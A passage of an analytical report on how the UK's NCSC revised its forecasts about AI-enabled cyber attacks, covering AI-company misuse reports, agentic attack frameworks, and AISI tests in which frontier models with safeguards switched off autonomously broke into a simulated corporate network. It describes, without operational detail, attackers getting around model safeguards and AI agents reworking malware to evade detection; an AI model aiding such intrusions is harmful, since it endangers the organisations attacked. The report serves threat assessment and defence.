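AI companies can see little beyond how people use their own products. Anthropic can report on Claude and Google on Gemini, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with either. A state that had trained a model on its own collection of malware would presumably run it privately too. These cases are therefore good evidence that attackers can do a lot without special training, but weak evidence that no state has tried such training.

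The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found rather than typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are. AI companies benefit from showing that they catch misuse, and security companies sell protection against the threats they describe. These interests are reasons to give more weight to recovered code and records than to statements about a new era, though they don't make the cases false.

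AI authorship is often difficult to prove. In one report, Check Point Research (2026) describes AI's role in making malware as "often invisible in the finished artifact". Its analysts thought VoidLink was the work of several people until the developer left files on an open server. Google's high confidence about the zero-day exploit depended on the style of the code, which included textbook explanations and an invented severity score. A more careful attacker would have removed these. The public record therefore overrepresents careless attackers and probably underrepresents skilled ones. Check Point Research (2026) similarly notes in a digest of early 2026 that most of the observable evidence comes from criminal forums, where users remain fairly unsophisticated and more capable attackers leave far fewer traces.

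The NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively, but all three can rise for other reasons. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025, confirms that attackers are adopting AI but emphasises the human and systemic failures that let them in.

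### More attackers, or better ones?

Anthropic concludes from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its evidence is strong on speed and scale, since single operators ran campaigns that would once have needed a team. But in the same report, Anthropic describes the attacks as familiar and says that none depended on an entirely novel technique. That is fair for most of the cases, but a little hard to reconcile with the report's accounts of unknown vulnerabilities.

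The NCSC's condition about exploit data applied only to malware that gets past current defences. Many attackers could reach a moderate level without proving it wrong, and the NCSC itself later judged it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would give more attackers the means to break into systems. The cases that matter most for the condition involve the most capable attackers. GTG-20006 was already among them. VoidLink's developer and the operators of GTG-10007 came close to that level with far fewer people than such work used to take, which counts against the NCSC's emphasis on resources and data. Their cases count much less against its emphasis on expertise, because they all seem to have had some expertise.

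Attackers' most automated operations have not been their stealthiest. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an undated case in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used a DeepSeek model to find targets and launch attacks without human help, but the confirmed damage came from manual exploitation. According to CyberInsider, Google said in its September 2026 report that it had not yet seen attackers use AI to find and exploit zero-days from start to finish against real targets.

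Two months later, Google announced that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the system worked from security updates, so the vulnerabilities already had fixes. The NCSC had expected AI to leave defenders less time to install updates by helping attackers find vulnerable machines faster, not by writing the exploits. The hackers gave up stealth for speed. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), their tools left "noisy forensic traces" even when they succeeded.

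## How has the NCSC changed its judgement since?

The NCSC has published two more assessments of AI and cyber attacks, one on 7 May 2025 and another in November 2026. Its officials have also returned to the subject in speeches, blog posts and annual reviews. The assessments and these other sources carry different weight, because a formal assessment uses "likely" as the yardstick defines it, while an official writing a blog post may use the word loosely.

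The NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, builds on the one from 2024. The table compares the two.

| | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A model needs quality exploit data before it can generate malware that evades detection | Attackers need quality training data, among other things, to use AI's full potential |
| Who benefits most | Highly capable states are almost certainly best placed | Only highly capable states can use the full potential in the near term |
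| Evasion | AI has "the potential", given the right data | Skilled attackers will highly likely use AI-enabled automation to aid evasion by 2027 |
| Automation | The work still relies on human expertise in the near term | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 |
| Breakthroughs | Assumes no significant breakthrough | "Technical surprise is likely" |

### Training data

In 2025 the NCSC dropped the phrase "quality exploit data" and the specific condition it set for malware that evades detection. It kept the more general claim that only highly capable states with the necessary investment, as well as "quality training data and expertise", would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations.

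The 2025 judgement is firmer than the 2024 one but also harder to disprove. In 2024 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that sophisticated uses would be restricted to attackers with data, expertise and resources, whether or not they were states. In 2025 it named only states and attached no probability. But "full potential" is a much higher bar than "sophisticated uses", and it would be hard to show that any criminal group had reached it. The 2025 claim could therefore stay true even if other attackers made a great deal of effective malware with AI.

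Other parts of the 2025 assessment give data a smaller role. The NCSC judged that the release of capable open-weight models had likely made it easier to build similar models and narrow tools, for both attack and defence. It also judged that AI was highly likely to make skilled attackers better at discovering and exploiting zero-days if they could fine-tune a model or build their own. It did not specify what data they would use for fine-tuning. Avery's experiment, presented three months later, suggests that they could generate this data with another open-weight model, as Avery did.

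In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers' work suits automation because it has a clear measure of success. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives his examples: an exploit works, or malware "calls home" (contacts its operator). Reinforcement learning needs this kind of signal and can use it in place of training examples. However, Chismon was comparing attackers with defenders, and is not reported to have drawn any conclusion about training data. The signal is also clearer for exploits than for evasion, because malware can call home while a security product is quietly recording it.

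It is much less clear whether the NCSC still regarded training data as a limit at the end of 2026. Its November assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, examines current AI-enabled threats and projects them to 2028. Press coverage of the agency's warnings that month and in December concentrated on ransomware, hostile states, open-weight models and unpatched systems. That coverage does not show whether the NCSC has kept or withdrawn its claim about data, because journalists could easily have left out such a technical point, and an agency can stop emphasising a judgement without changing its mind.

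### Evasion

The NCSC's 2025 forecast on evasion applied to "skilled cyber actors" in general and set no condition about data. The agency thought these actors would almost certainly keep experimenting with automation, including rapid changes to their malware and its supporting infrastructure.

The NCSC assessed different things in 2024 and 2025, so the two judgements don't show that its estimate rose from below 50% to above 80%. The 2024 judgement was about a model that generates malware able to evade detection, while the 2025 judgement was about automation that aids evasion, which is much easier to achieve. An attacker who used AI only to replace servers more often would meet the 2025 description. The judgement still changed, because the agency now expected AI to help with evasion and did not make this depend on rare data. By August 2026, GTG-20006, the suspected Russian group that had AI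 agents rework flagged malware, had done roughly what the NCSC described.

In a post on 24 November 2026, the NCSC described a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Many involved agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security testing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC considered this activity noisy and so easy to detect, but warned that this might change "if future frameworks prioritise stealth". The remark suggests that the frameworks' developers have so far given stealth a low priority. It is only slight evidence about what would happen if they tried to make attacks stealthy, and in the passages Martin quotes, the NCSC did not mention a shortage of data as the obstacle.

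The agency's most prominent recent forecast about malware also doesn't settle whether AI can produce malware that evades detection. In its Annual Review of 3 November 2026, the NCSC judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure by 2028, according to Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*. "AI-powered" could describe malware that a model wrote, or malware that queries a model while it runs, as LameHug did. Neither has to be good at evading detection, because ransomware only has to stay unnoticed until it locks the victim's files, and many victims have weak defences. The forecast is more confident than anything the NCSC wrote about malware and exploit data in 2024, but it concerns an easier task than making malware that evades detection.

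### Who benefits

In 2025 the NCSC expected most attackers other than highly capable states to use or repurpose commercial and open-weight models. It judged that companies selling hacking tools would almost certainly add AI to their products. Skilled criminals were highly likely to focus on getting around the safeguards on existing models and then sell AI-enabled tools as a service. Novices would improve from a low starting level, mostly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption. Little of this was new, since the agency had already predicted in 2024 that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools.

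By November 2026, according to Martin, the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. The framework getting the most attention was Artex, which the FBI said both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using. The NCSC also wrote that the AI agents' tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The uplift came from speed, low cost, exhaustive searching and immediate learning from failed attempts. This fits the 2024 judgement that AI would mainly make existing techniques more efficient, but not the expectation that only attackers who were already capable would get any uplift in developing exploits.

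The clearest change is in how soon the NCSC expects powerful models to reach everyone else. Peter Haigh discussed this in an NCSC blog post of 1 December 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, KBY Technologies' account of the post, reports that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, according to AISI's work. The NCSC therefore expects open-weight models to have cyber capability comparable to that of the latest commercial models during 2027. A lag of four to six months from the mid-November release of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would end between March and May.

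If that happens, an attacker will be able to download a model with skills the NCSC regards as a major advance, without collecting data or training anything. In 2024 the agency saw only a realistic possibility that expertise, resources and data would matter less over time. The new forecast goes much further on access to models, but it does not directly address malware that evades detection.

The NCSC still ranks states first, and it now names China as the state best placed to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that China "highly likely has the intent" as well. According to the Annual Review, it is highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue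 their geopolitical goals by 2028. These judgements don't require states to have better training data, because a state could be best placed for other reasons, such as more skilled operators, more money, or access to networks it broke into years ago.

### Automation

In 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" up to 2027, a probability of 25% to 35%, because skilled people would need to "remain in the loop". AISI's tests in 2026 have cast doubt on that reason.

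The simulated network that Claude Mythos Preview took over in April was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a route through it. AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find its own way in.

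GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's simulation in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its simulations before.

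The test had several limits:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do with them. They may be a better guide to future open-weight models, whose users can remove safeguards.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.
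- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

The lack of a security team matters most for the NCSC's original judgement, because without one AISI did not measure whether a model could avoid detection. The results also do not show whether exploit data in OpenAI's training helped. They do show that a company has built a model that can find and carry out a complex attack without human help, at a cost a small criminal group could afford.

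According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC responded by warning readers not to conclude that AI can now reliably break into every well-defended organisation. The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of government-backed security standards. It also thought such attacks would likely be detectable. The phrase "possible – perhaps likely" is not on the yardstick and could mean anything from well under 50% to 75%.

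The 2025 forecast has not clearly failed. It was about advanced attacks, and Google's "first fully automated AI cyberattack" in November 2026 used vulnerabilities that already had fixes and left plenty of traces. But the NCSC's reason for the forecast now looks weak. If a model can solve Zero Energy alone, attackers may still need skilled people to stay hidden from a security team, but probably not to find a route through the network.

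The NCSC's warning about technical surprise was more realistic than assuming there would be none, but it makes the forecast harder to interpret because the agency did not explain whether its probabilities already allowed for surprises. If the 25% to 35% estimate excluded a surprise that the agency considered likely, the real chance of fully automated advanced attacks was higher. Haigh's post also indirectly acknowledged how quickly such estimates age. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now regards an organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date, and the NCSC's own assessment dates from May 2025.

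The agency has also been revising its view of automated defence. In spring 2026, AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced a joint post with the NCSC about using AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate responses, so that defenders could keep an advantage. In September, Chismon was less hopeful about the short term, because a failed attack does an attacker little harm, while a mistaken defensive action can shut down the system it was meant to protect. In November, the NCSC wrote that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" but was "not a given", according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). These positions are compatible, because defenders' control of their own networks is a lasting advantage even though they cannot yet safely let AI act on those networks.

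### From malware to vulnerabilities

The NCSC has also shifted its attention from AI-generated malware to the use of AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities. It could change its emphasis in this way without changing its view of malware. In 2025 the NCSC judged that the most significant development in AI and cyber security would highly likely come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. It mentioned malware mainly as something attackers were already producing in "basic" form or changing automatically to evade detection.

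Horne made known vulnerabilities a central theme of a speech in June 2026. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports his count of state-linked attacks on critical infrastructure since the start of the year. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* adds the NCSC's forecast that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale. A year earlier, the NCSC had thought it "almost certain" that AI would make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027. The 2026 forecast is less certain but describes a larger event, so the change in wording does not show that the NCSC had become less worried.

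The NCSC has grown more concerned about how quickly vulnerabilities are exploited. In 2025 it noted that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. In December 2026 it asked organisations to install updates on internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)".

This shift makes exploit data less important to the threat as the NCSC now describes it. An attacker who uses a known vulnerability doesn't need a secret collection of exploits, since the flaw is public and the fix can help a model work out how to exploit the flaw. An attacker may not need advanced malware either. Constantin reports from the Annual Review that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with exploitation of public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of remote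 services. This figure covers only detected attacks, so it may understate the role of malware that evades detection.

Horne told the review's audience that AI had not "invented new ways to attack us", but had made it possible to find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a previously unimaginable scale. The evidence at that point was mostly about finding weaknesses. Software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, but Martin notes that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match. Three weeks later the NCSC reported its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The two reports do not necessarily conflict, since attackers can use AI in a larger share of their attacks before the total number of attacks rises.
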